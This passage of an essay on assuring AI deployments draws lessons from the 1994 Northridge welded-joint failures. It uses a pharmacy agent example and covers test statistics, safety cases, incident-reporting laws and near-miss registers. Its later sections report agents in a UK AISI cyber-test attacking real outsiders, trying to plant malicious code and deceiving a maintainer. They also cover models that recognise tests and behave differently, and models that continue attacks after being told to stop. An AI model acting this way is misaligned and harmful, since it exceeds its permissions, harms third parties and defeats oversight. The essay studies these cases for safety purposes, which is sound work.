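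Plausible wrong answers do the most harm at moderate levels. At 20%, dangerous approvals go out on 16 of 20 days, and the queue looks normal on most of those days. At 50%, the alarm usually stops automatic approval early, so the pharmacy loses basic service but approves fewer dangerous renewals. The bell-curve formula can't describe a risk that rises and then falls as wrong answers become more common.

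Testers therefore can't assume that a deployment that copes with a large disturbance will also cope with a small one. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) note that a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will also withstand slower crashes, because physics relates the outcomes at different speeds. They argue that there is no comparable theory for predicting an AI model's behaviour on new cases from its test results. The pharmacy knows some of the rules that govern its deployment, such as how fast a queue grows, so it can extrapolate from tests of those parts more safely than from tests of the model's decisions.

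The trials also need fault-free runs for comparison. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. When runs with faults were compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced the agents' ability to recover. A tester who compared each of those runs with a single fault-free run would have mistaken ordinary variation for the effects of the other faults.

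Testers should also log the information the agent received during each run. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent later received information that contradicted the error. An agent that ignored that information needs a different remedy from one that never got it. Results from the trial days carry over to real ones only if the agent behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

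### What a clean record can prove

Even the zeros in the table are weak evidence, as the 3/n rule of thumb shows. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. For small n the exact formula gives a slightly lower bound. With 20 clean days the bound is 14%, so at the 2% level basic service might still fail on as many as one day in seven.

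Suppose the pharmacy wants to show that fewer than 1 renewal in 100,000 is harmful. It needs 300,000 trials (3 × 100,000) without a harmful renewal, which takes 150 days at 2,000 a day. One harmful renewal during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials, or 237 days. Even then, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow one harmful renewal every 50 days.

The model and the conditions it runs under have to stay the same throughout the trials. If the supplier replaces the model after 90 days, the pharmacy has 180,000 trials of a model it no longer uses. The count would also be misleading if a single update caused errors in many renewals at once.

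A renewal counts as a clean trial only if someone would have noticed any harm it caused. The pharmacists have time to examine about 100 approvals a day, so if only those count, collecting 300,000 trials would take more than eight years.

### Staged exposure

A regulator can also limit how many people an unproven system reaches while evidence accumulates. Suppose a state lets a company run a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

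If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, it is 0.6%. The review would very probably catch an AI that chose wrongly for one patient in a hundred, since that AI would have less than a 1% chance of getting all 500 cases right. An AI that chose wrongly for one patient in a thousand would have a 61% chance.

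Those numbers may well be good enough for a skin cream that a patient can stop using, but they would not be for a blood thinner. They also include only mistakes the physician recognises, which could exclude side effects that appear later.

The stages protect patients in ways that don't depend on the statistics. During the first 100 cases, the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. The weekly sample can catch a sudden change. If the physician checked 20 cases a week and an update made a tenth of the prescriptions wrong, the physician would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. But success on ordinary cases doesn't show what the service would do if its patient records were wrong or its reviewing physician were overwhelmed. The company would have to inject those faults to find out.

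### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Engineers of critical systems such as aircraft controls don't rely on test records alone. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) summarises the engineers' process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do there, and search for hazards. They set safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates, and check that these cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements. Finally, they make an overall argument that the system is safe enough.

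Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in the requirements, and none to mistakes in the final verification. Those mistakes may begin with an overlooked hazard. For example, before the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the requirements did not cover the failure of a single sensor. The pharmacy could likewise test its agent thoroughly against a requirement that omitted weekly doses.

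For the most serious failures, the tolerable rate can be below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this through operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers are normally confident in software because they understand how it works in every circumstance. Developers of a learned model can't rely on that, so they fall back on methods such as random tests and deliberate attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these deliver "very low confidence", and that critical systems need different methods because more effort with everyday ones won't provide enough confidence.

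The overall argument is called a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The pharmacy might claim that no urgent patient will go without a decision if the database becomes unreadable. Its evidence would be the trial days, and in its argument it would have to explain why those days resemble a real failure.

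Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to attack each part with *defeaters*, which are recorded doubts. One defeater might be that all the old requests came from a quiet month. The pharmacy would have to refute it, perhaps by repeating the trials with requests from its busiest week, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished only when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. A doubt that occurs to no one would still pass unnoticed. Inviting outsiders to write a *counter-case*, which argues that the system is unsafe, may uncover more doubts, but outsiders can miss some too.

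A safety case can allow for doubts nobody has thought of if it includes an estimate of how bad things would be if the case were wrong. Suppose the pharmacy is 95% sure that at most 1 renewal in 100,000 is harmful, and that otherwise the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The expected rate could then reach 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 in 100,000. Five-sixths of that comes from the possibility of being wrong, and more clean trials would hardly change the expected rate. If limits outside the agent kept the worst case to 1 in 10,000, that figure would fall to about 1.5 in 100,000, whatever the unknown doubt turned out to be.

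A safety case can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may change a model without the owner's control or knowledge, and that people discover some of a model's capabilities only after it is in use. The pharmacy's case should therefore name the exact model version it covers. If the supplier changes the model, automatic approval should stop until the pharmacy repeats the trials the case relies on.

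## Revising the rules after a failure

A product can pass its tests and still be faulty if the tests leave out the conditions that make it fail. Builders may then repeat the fault for decades, until an accident exposes it and someone changes the rules. This happened with welded steel frames, which American engineers considered among the safest structures until the Northridge earthquake of January 1994.

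### A joint that passed its tests

A *moment frame* resists sideways force through rigid joints between its beams and columns, so it needs no diagonal braces or solid walls. In a strong earthquake, the beams should yield near the joints while the joints hold.

By the 1970s, builders in the western United States usually welded the flanges of a beam (the flat top and bottom of its I shape) to the column and bolted the web between them. According to Hamburger's *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, this joint became standard after Egor Popov and a colleague published tests supporting it in 1972. It also cost roughly half as much as a fully bolted alternative.

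The 1972 tests already contained a warning. Reis and Bonowitz report in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* that four of the five specimens with bolted webs fractured abruptly, yet the researchers who ran the tests remarked on the joint's excellent ductility. In 1985 Popov's team tested the design for a 47-storey tower in San Francisco, using beams 18 inches deep although the tower's were to be 36. One specimen had an obvious defect, and five of the other seven broke abruptly, but the team concluded that it had verified the design.

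Researchers tended to blame such failures on bad workmanship and to expect better work on a real building site. Two of them, Engelhardt and Husain, suspected that bad welds might be common, but a prominent welding expert replied that it was "wrong and very much out of line" to assume so. In Engelhardt and Husain's own tests, only one joint in eight bent as far as they thought a severe earthquake would require. They published that result a month before the Northridge earthquake. Popov later regretted not having been "sufficiently loudmouthed" about the joint's failures.

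Meanwhile, builders were moving further from what anyone had tested. To save labour, they used fewer joints and larger beams. They also adopted a faster welding process, whose most common weld metal had no guaranteed resistance to cracking. No test programme before Northridge used a beam deeper than 24 inches, but many of the joints that broke there held beams 30 or 36 inches deep. The steel had changed too. Engineers specified a grade that yields at 36,000 pounds per square inch, but mills often delivered steel that yielded at about 50,000, nearly 1.4 times the specified strength. The extra strength endangered the welds, much as an over-strong beam endangers a column.

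The 1988 edition of the Uniform Building Code accepted the standard joint as adequate without further proof. An engineer who preferred another joint, even out of distrust for the standard one, had to design the alternative for 125% of the beam's bending strength. Hamburger describes this as a requirement to use the standard joint unless the engineer could prove that another would work.

### Broken joints in buildings that looked sound

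After the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake, workers at the Getty museum, then under construction, noticed cracks in the exposed steel joints. At Santa Clarita City Hall, an engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell out. Many other damaged buildings stood straight and had little visible damage, so inspectors had to strip off the finishes and fireproofing to find the cracks.

The joints had broken with hardly any yielding. The SAC Steel Project's *Lessons from Inspection, Evaluation, Repair and Construction of Welded Steel Moment Frames* draws on interviews with engineers, inspectors, contractors and officials who had dealt with the damage. Of the thousands of joints they had surveyed, only two or three had bent significantly. None of the engineers had expected brittle failure. A few admitted to earlier doubts but had felt they had no basis for rejecting the code's assumptions.

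No welded steel moment frame collapsed in the Northridge earthquake, and the broken joints did not kill or seriously injure anyone. The buildings met the code's basic aim, though not in the way their designers intended.

Estimates of the number of damaged buildings vary widely. The first trade reports suggested about a dozen. The SAC Steel Project's *Project Description* gives more than 200, but Reis and Bonowitz call that figure unsupported and think about 100 is right. In their data, 155 buildings had enough inspected joints to judge, and 90 of those had at least one fracture. *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction* (Hamburger, 2000) reports damage in about a third of the nearly 200 buildings that owners inspected under a Los Angeles ordinance, which would be about 65.

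The highest figures came largely from two mistakes. Inspectors at first counted flaws left by the original welders as earthquake damage, and these flaws made up about two-thirds of everything they reported. People also mistook lists of buildings awaiting inspection for lists of damaged ones. The gap between 90 and 65 is harder to explain. Part of it may be due to Reis and Bonowitz using records that included about two dozen buildings outside the city, since owners had inspected some of those buildings because other damage was already obvious.

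A count also depends on how thoroughly people inspect. In the median building, about 5% of inspected joints were broken. If the breaks were scattered at random, an inspector who opened 16 joints in such a building would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would mean opening 59 joints. At the $800 to $1,200 per joint that the interviewees quoted, this would cost about $47,000 to $71,000 before repairs.

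Some earlier inspections had been worthless. The interviewees described columns with "OK" chalked beside joints still covered in fireproofing. The pharmacy could have the same problem if its log recorded that a pharmacist had approved a case but not whether anyone had opened the original order.

### Earlier warnings, and Kobe

People had found such cracks after earthquakes before Northridge. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, inspectors found more cracked welds than before in two Los Angeles towers that were under construction when it struck. One team called the possibility of earthquake damage "disquieting", though experts still disagree about whether the shaking caused those cracks. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, an inspector in the San Francisco Bay Area found a broken joint in a stairwell, similar to those found later at Northridge.

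Few people followed up these discoveries. According to Hamburger, engineers didn't understand what the fractures meant and didn't tell the rest of the profession about them. Owners eventually inspected about 30 Bay Area buildings, nearly all after Northridge, and five had damage. In one of the five, inspectors looked at about 16 joints in 1996 and found 12 visibly damaged. The final count was 107 damaged joints, and the building had stood in that condition for more than six years.

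Steel frames had a good reputation largely because little damage to them had been reported. Few welded moment frames had been through strong shaking, and after each earthquake investigators concentrated on the concrete and masonry buildings that had obviously failed. People made a similar mistake with the CTV building in Christchurch, which had passed a rapid safety check five months before it collapsed.

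On 17 January 1995, exactly a year after Northridge, an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan. According to Hamburger's policy guide, it damaged several hundred steel buildings, and 50 older ones collapsed. Japanese researchers confirmed finding problems like those at Northridge. The SAC project description instead reports that 10% of Kobe's steel buildings designed to current standards collapsed. The policy guide is probably more reliable, since it appeared at the end of the research and the project description also contains the unsupported count for Northridge.

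The Kobe earthquake therefore showed that steel buildings can collapse, but not that broken welds would bring down a modern one. American researchers did later conclude that frames with the old joint were more likely to collapse than engineers would accept in a new building.

### Who could change the rules

Builders in Los Angeles kept using the joint through the spring of 1994. City officials knew about the fractures but had neither the legal authority nor enough data to stop its use. The city council passed an emergency ordinance in July, and on 1 August, 28 weeks after the earthquake, the city suspended the rule that approved the joint. In September the organisation responsible for the Uniform Building Code replaced the standard joint in the code with a requirement to prove each design by bending test specimens back and forth. California later passed a law that let its building standards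 commission adopt emergency rules between regular revisions.

Officials had withdrawn the old joint before anyone had a proven replacement. Many developers switched to other kinds of structure because testing took time and a failed test could end a project. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) funded the SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of three engineering organisations, to develop better guidance. The research took six years and cost $12 million. The partnership published interim guidelines in August 1995 and final recommendations in 2000.

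The researchers found many causes. The joint concentrated stress at its weakest point. Welders often sat on top of the beam and had to interrupt the lower weld at its middle, which left defects there. A steel bar left in place after welding hid the defects from inspectors. Brittle weld metal, larger beams and stronger steel made matters worse. If officials had ordered only better welding, several of these faults would have remained.

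People who revise rules after a failure can repeat the mistake they are correcting. When officials began to accept new joints after two or three successful tests, Reis and Bonowitz objected that the officials were ignoring reliability, as engineers had done before Northridge. By the formula used earlier for clean records, three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

Early evidence can also be misleading. The first damage reports helped persuade code writers to adopt the redundancy factor, but later work found no useful correlation between redundancy and damage. The rule may still be sound, because spare joints are meant to keep a building standing after some have broken, whether or not they make breakage less likely, but the damage counts are not proof that it works.

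### What to do with existing buildings

A new code doesn't make existing buildings safer, and thousands of American buildings had the old joint. Los Angeles considered requiring owners to inspect and repair all of those in the city. Many objected because their buildings were in use, and finding damage would leave owners in financial uncertainty until engineers agreed on how to repair it. Officials reduced the number of affected buildings from about 1,000 to 300 by limiting the area, then exempted housing. They also excluded downtown, where inspectors had done too little for anyone to be sure the buildings were sound. The city council passed the ordinance in February 1995, a month after the Kobe earthquake.

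The SAC interviewees said that most owners just restored broken joints to their original condition, and that owners asked for something stronger only when a government agency was paying. Restoring the joints this way leaves a building about as vulnerable as it was before the earthquake.

Strengthening an existing building is called *retrofit*. Hamburger's policy guide puts the cost at $10 to $30 or more per square foot, compared with $70 to $125 for the shell of a new steel building. It says the savings rarely justify the cost unless an earthquake could kill many people or interrupt something valuable.

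Suppose a 200,000-square-foot office would cost $4 million to retrofit, at $20 per square foot. If a damaging earthquake comes once a century on average, and the retrofit would save $20 million each time, the average saving is $200,000 a year. Over 30 years, at a discount rate of 5%, those savings are worth about $3.1 million today, so the owner would lose money. If the building were a hospital and closing it after an earthquake would cost another $20 million, the savings would be worth about $6.1 million and the retrofit would pay for itself.

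Owners can reduce the cost of strengthening a building by waiting until tenants move out, since much of the expense comes from displacing people and restoring finishes. A city could therefore set a deadline of several years and let owners choose when to do the work. If an owner works floor by floor, an engineer should check each stage, because a half-strengthened building can be unsafe in new ways.

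Software is often easier to retrofit. Once one pharmacy has written a rule that holds any order more than twice the size of the last, another can copy it with little work beyond testing. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could protect later customers by changing its own system. But a flawed fix that reaches everyone on the same day can break all their systems at once. And a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies.

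### What AI developers must report

Northridge suggests that after a failure, someone must inspect systems that still look sound, someone must pool the findings, and an authority must be able to change the rules quickly and must decide what happens to systems already in use. By December 2026, American states had begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, and these reports supply part of the shared data.

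California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

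The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The first two are tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and losing control of a model, when either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

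New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An amendment now identifies these developers by revenue instead of computing cost, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The risk-management publisher IRMI reports that the reporting form will require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. California's form requires the same four things.

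An Illinois law, SB 315, will add annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors can look for problems before anyone reports them, so the audits come closer than the reporting laws to an inspection for hidden faults.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, or caused far less than it might have. California's law covers near misses only when they involve deception. A building law with the same emphasis on harm would not have required anyone to report the cracked welds at Northridge, since they seriously injured nobody and each building cost far less than $1 billion to repair. California's law would not cover the PocketOS deletion either. It probably would not cover a July 2026 incident in which a model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute submitted malicious code to a real software project, since the institute reported no resulting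 harm and the model targeted outsiders, not its developer.

The difference between 72 hours and 15 days also matters less than it seems, because California's 15 days start at discovery. The owner of the Bay Area building with 107 damaged joints could have met either deadline in 1996, more than six years after the earthquake, because neither requires anyone to look for failures.

California will keep the reports out of public records. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. A pharmacy can't learn which safeguard failed from a summary that gives only the number of incidents. Still, confidentiality can help investigators. In 1994 a Los Angeles task force persuaded engineers, contractors and building owners to share data partly by keeping it private. But Reis and Bonowitz later published the damage building by building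 so that others could check the counts.

The California law does not let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a faulty design everywhere, as Los Angeles did with the joint. It requires another department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of who the law covers, but only the Legislature can change them. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its reporting duties. The pharmacy has no such duties, because they apply to the developer of a model and the pharmacy only uses one.

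### The AI Incident Database and near misses

The AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of events. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event. The database counts alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment as incidents. It recorded the PocketOS deletion, for example.

In practice, the database's editors depend mainly on news stories and other public accounts. A faulty prescription renewal that a pharmacist corrects will seldom make the news, and the editors can't demand logs or make a system's owner look for hidden failures. Public accounts often leave out the model version, the permissions or the reason a safeguard failed. They can also be wrong, as the first reports about the erased Swedish television series were.

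The database also lacks a denominator. If it records twice as many incidents as it did the year before, the systems may have become more dangerous, or people may be using them twice as much or reporting incidents more often. Inspectors at Northridge could divide the number of broken joints by the number they had opened.

A register of near misses at pharmacies could supply both numbers. Suppose 100 pharmacies use the same agent, and each handles 20 weekly-dose renewals a day, or 7,300 a year. Once a year at each pharmacy, a pharmacist catches the agent misreading a weekly dose. Staff at any one pharmacy would see little cause for concern. But the register would show 100 cases in 730,000 renewals, a rate of 1 in 7,300, which would be a good reason to look for cases that nobody caught.

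The search should then include pharmacies that have had no complaints. Each could re-examine 59 past approvals of weekly doses, which would give it a 95% chance of finding the fault if 5% of them were affected. A random sample of 59 from all approvals would include few or no weekly doses, because only one renewal in a hundred involves one. At the observed rate of 1 in 7,300, however, even a pharmacy that checked 59 weekly-dose approvals would usually find no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding one at that rate, the pharmacies would have to check about 22,000 weekly-dose approvals in total, or 220 each.

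These numbers support a common register with a legal duty to report near misses, though no such duty applies to the pharmacy. But staff would spend time on reports, and some owners might stop looking for problems so they had nothing to declare. The law could reduce that temptation by requiring a minimum number of checks and by treating a prompt report more leniently than a hidden fault. The register would also have to separate faults from harmless oddities, or it might repeat the inflated counts of 1994.

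### Whether models change too quickly

One objection is that AI changes too fast for this kind of revision. Final guidance on steel frames took more than six years. If the pharmacy's supplier replaced its model every four months, it would go through 18 models in six years, and rules based on the first model's faults might be useless by then.

Officials don't have to wait for final guidance. Los Angeles suspended the joint in 28 weeks, and interim guidelines followed within 19 months. An AI regulator could work in the same stages and move faster, because testers can repeat a failed renewal thousands of times in a day, while building and breaking a full-size joint is slow. But a pharmacy that is sending out wrong doses can't wait 28 weeks, so it needs the authority to stop automatic approval itself within the hour.

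Rules written after a failure should apply to the deployment instead of the model. A rule that "the agent must read 'once weekly' correctly" may be obsolete as soon as a new model gets it right and makes a different mistake, whereas a rule that "no order may be more than twice the size of the last without a pharmacist's approval" remains useful whichever model is running. So do limits on what the agent's account can change, how many renewals can go out before a check, and how many cases each pharmacist may review. A model change should still trigger new tests, but the owner would not have to rewrite the requirements each time.

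The history of the steel joint shows the risk of relying too much on this reply. The joint looked much the same in 1990 as in 1972, and engineers kept the same rule for it while the beams, steel and welding changed. A deployment can change in the same way. The pharmacy might keep its limit of 300 approvals between checks while its range of drugs grows from fifty to five hundred, or while the agent gains permission to message patients. The rule would look the same, but nobody would have tested it under the new conditions.

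Each rule should therefore state the conditions under which it was tested. For the pharmacy, these might be 2,000 requests a day, four pharmacists, fifty drugs and a list of the agent's permissions. If any of them changed by more than a stated margin, the rule would lapse until the pharmacy repeated the trials. A similar condition limiting the steel joint to beams no deeper than those in the tests would have ruled out many of the joints that broke.

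### Failures that leave no second chance

A harder objection is that people can learn from a disaster only if they survive it. Engineers could take their time studying the steel frames because the buildings were still standing and people in Los Angeles had other kinds of buildings to live and work in. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that society could not recover from, no one would be able to revise the rules afterward.

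Most of the useful evidence at Northridge came from damage short of collapse, and much of it had been available earlier. The laboratory fractures, the cracked welds of 1971 and the broken joint of 1989 killed nobody. If anyone had put them together, the code could have changed before the earthquake in January 1994. People can learn the same lessons from near misses and deliberate tests to failure as from a disaster, with much less harm, provided that they record the results and take them seriously. Hamburger writes that the profession has also become more careful about adopting new methods on a large scale. When adoption is slower, a hidden fault reaches fewer buildings, or fewer patients, before someone finds it.

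Revising the rules after near misses prevents large failures only if smaller ones come first, as they did with weak welds. An AI system might behave well in every minor case and fail only when the opportunity is large, or two safeguards might share a flaw that doesn't show until both are needed at once. In either case, a register with no near misses would not show that the deployment was safe.

Revising the rules comes too late for failures that can't be undone, so the designer has to limit the damage in advance. The pharmacy can recover from 300 wrong renewals and learn from them because its staff can recall them all in a day, but it can't undo a lethal dose that a patient has already taken. An owner can responsibly plan to learn from mistakes only where limits outside the agent keep every mistake small enough to correct.

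## Whether the method suits a system that acts on its own

External limits keep an agent's mistakes small only while they hold, and a capable agent may find ways around them. Earthquake engineers don't have this problem because they can rely on four premises, which they seldom need to state: the ground shakes the same way whatever they build on it, steel and concrete behave in a building as they did in the laboratory, the designers know what the building is for, and the damage stays in or near the building.

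An advanced AI agent might break all four premises. Seismic methods could then make matters worse, because an owner would trust limits and test results that the agent could defeat. The comparison below, which is inferred from building practice, suggests that each broken premise weakens some of the borrowed ideas and leaves others usable.

### A load that depends on the design

The first premise is only roughly true even of buildings, since a stiff building usually experiences more force than a flexible one in the same earthquake. But engineers can calculate that difference, and strengthening one joint doesn't direct the next earthquake at a weaker one.

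An agent that meets a barrier may try another route. Suppose software could send an unapproved order to the pharmacy's dispensary in ten ways, and staff block nine of them. A fault that triggers one of the ten at random now does harm one time in ten. An agent that keeps trying until something works does harm every time, so the nine barriers hardly protect the pharmacy from it, even though they prevent most accidents.

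The tie formula for buildings includes only part of the weight of people and furniture, because an explosion is unlikely to happen when every floor is full. But an agent, or someone steering it, could wait for a day when two of the four pharmacists are away.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw agents look for other routes while measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. It had given them a simulated network to break into, with internet access and without the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to its task, and to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting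 harm.

AISI concluded that the agents did this to finish their assigned job. The job was hard, and errors in the setup sometimes made it look impossible to do within the rules, though some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. A barrier may therefore lead to more attempts to get past it. At the pharmacy, an agent that can't complete a renewal should always have an easy, permitted way to give up, such as passing the case to a pharmacist.

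The frequency of such behaviour also depends heavily on what the owner asks for and allows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or more than one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which the company's models got into outside organisations' systems. The company then searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of the records had been flagged for signs of internet access, and most of the rest gave the model little opportunity for such behaviour. The pharmacy can't use either rate to predict what its own agent would do.

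This weakens every idea that relies on a frequency, including hazard curves and break-even calculations, as well as fragility curves based on randomly chosen faults. Performance levels, assumed loss and the worst-output calculation are less affected, because none of them depends on how often a part fails or why. Capacity design works only if the agent can't reach the strong links.

### Materials that may recognise the test

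The steel joints that broke in the Northridge earthquake had passed laboratory tests, but engineers could later measure how the buildings differed from the test specimens, such as in the depth of their beams. An AI model may behave differently in a test simply because it detects that it is being tested.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July test. Mythos 5 tried to attack an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the company's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. The paper could not determine how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

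A test can also overstate the risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent recognises 90% of trials as tests and behaves well in all of those. Then only 30,000 trials in a clean record of 300,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of harmful renewals rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the agent recognises every trial, the record provides no evidence of how it behaves in real use. The pharmacy would have no good way to find out what share of the trials the agent had recognised.

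Questioning the agent is not a substitute. In replays of the July incident, six of seven models often continued an attack that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays even after researchers plainly instructed it, in its working notes, not to attack. A model can also mistake real use for a test. Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model reasoned it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. At that rate, the pharmacy's agent would treat about 15 of its 2,000 daily patients as simulated.

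These experiments all involved cybersecurity, and the researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, so the figures may not apply to prescriptions. The results are still a good reason not to base a safety case on how the agent behaves in trials.

Tests of everything around the agent remain sound. To check whether the counter stops approvals at 300, testers can replace the agent with a short program that approves every request at top speed, or one that marks every case urgent. Such a program can't recognise a test, and it can produce the worst permitted output on demand.

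### Damage that leaves the site

A collapsing building can damage its neighbours but not a building in another city, whereas an agent with an internet connection can cause harm anywhere. In the four incidents Anthropic described, its models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the test, so the models did have access, even though everyone was relying on them being cut off.

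The runs in AISI's test were not fully separate either. One agent left messages and accounts online, and agents in later runs found and used them. An engineer who tests ten beams can assume that one test doesn't affect the next. The 3/n rule requires this independence, so testers of AI agents have to clear away whatever each run leaves behind.

Damage that travels weakens the limit on spread more than any other part of the method. The British limit of 100 square metres works because an engineer can measure a floor, and the limit of 20 patients works because the pharmacy has a list of them. If the agent can send messages to any address, nobody can count the people its worst output might reach. The designer then has to remove the agent's connections until that count is possible, perhaps leaving only those to the database, the dispensary and the pharmacists' queue.

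AISI drew a similar lesson, writing in its October account of the incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026). The timing supports this, because staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, three days before the alert. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations.

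### A purpose nobody can write down

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, makes the most direct case against borrowing from engineering. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a capable person can. Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, alongside colleagues who built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The essay partly replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a dumb mistake to reject other fields' safety practices and wanted hundreds of pages specifying how an AI should behave.

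Byrnes describes high-reliability engineering as starting from three kinds of knowledge. Engineers know what the thing should do in every situation they care about. They know the conditions it will meet, including attempted sabotage. And they understand how it works well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They compare test measurements with those predictions, and a mismatch points to something they had overlooked, which is how they catch failures that nobody listed.

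Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. The AGI would be valuable because it too would do things no one had thought of, so nobody could write down what it should be doing at a given moment or describe the world it would be acting in. Nobody understands such a system well enough to predict its behaviour, either.

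Byrnes still thinks AI developers need these practices. The solar instrument had to work the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere, and AGIs likewise have to make acceptable decisions the first time they have a chance to entrench their own power irreversibly. Byrnes calls the practices "the bare minimum" for such a task, which would be hopeless without them and very difficult even with them. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes admits to not knowing how anyone would write or test such a specification.

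Gradual progress doesn't reassure Byrnes either. If people fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one at a tenth of the power and then at a fifth doesn't make the full-power weapon safe. The same is true of increasing faults in steps until a deployment fails. Engineers can do that with a computer model of a building because a simulated collapse hurts nobody.

Performance levels have no meaning unless the system's purpose is known. The pharmacy can define basic service because everyone knows what a renewal is. But nobody could say in advance what basic service means for a business that an AI has yet to invent, or what a simple controller should do if it took over halfway through. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger against a general agent than against the pharmacy's. Byrnes also doubts that the AGI in question will be a language model. The argument still partly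 applies to the pharmacy, because nobody understands its agent well enough to predict the agent's decisions from its parts.

### Replies to Byrnes

Commenters on the essay suggested several ways to keep some of the engineering. One proposed aiming for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, and pointed out that vehicle engineering makes cars safer even though it doesn't solve every problem they cause.

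Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car for a dry indoor track when people will eventually drive it fast in cold rain. A language model might do a specific thing correctly 99.99% of the time in familiar conditions and still go badly wrong in strange ones. The disagreement depends on whether the owner can keep the system in familiar conditions. At the pharmacy, the software limit of fifty drugs does this. The remaining danger is that the owner will widen the system's use because doing so is more profitable, as Byrnes expects companies in general to do.

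Another commenter cited the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose methods treat accidents as failures of control. Designers can specify the outcomes they don't want, and the states in which something beyond their control could cause those outcomes, without having to specify everything a system does. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, the design has to keep the device from being outside during a thunderstorm.

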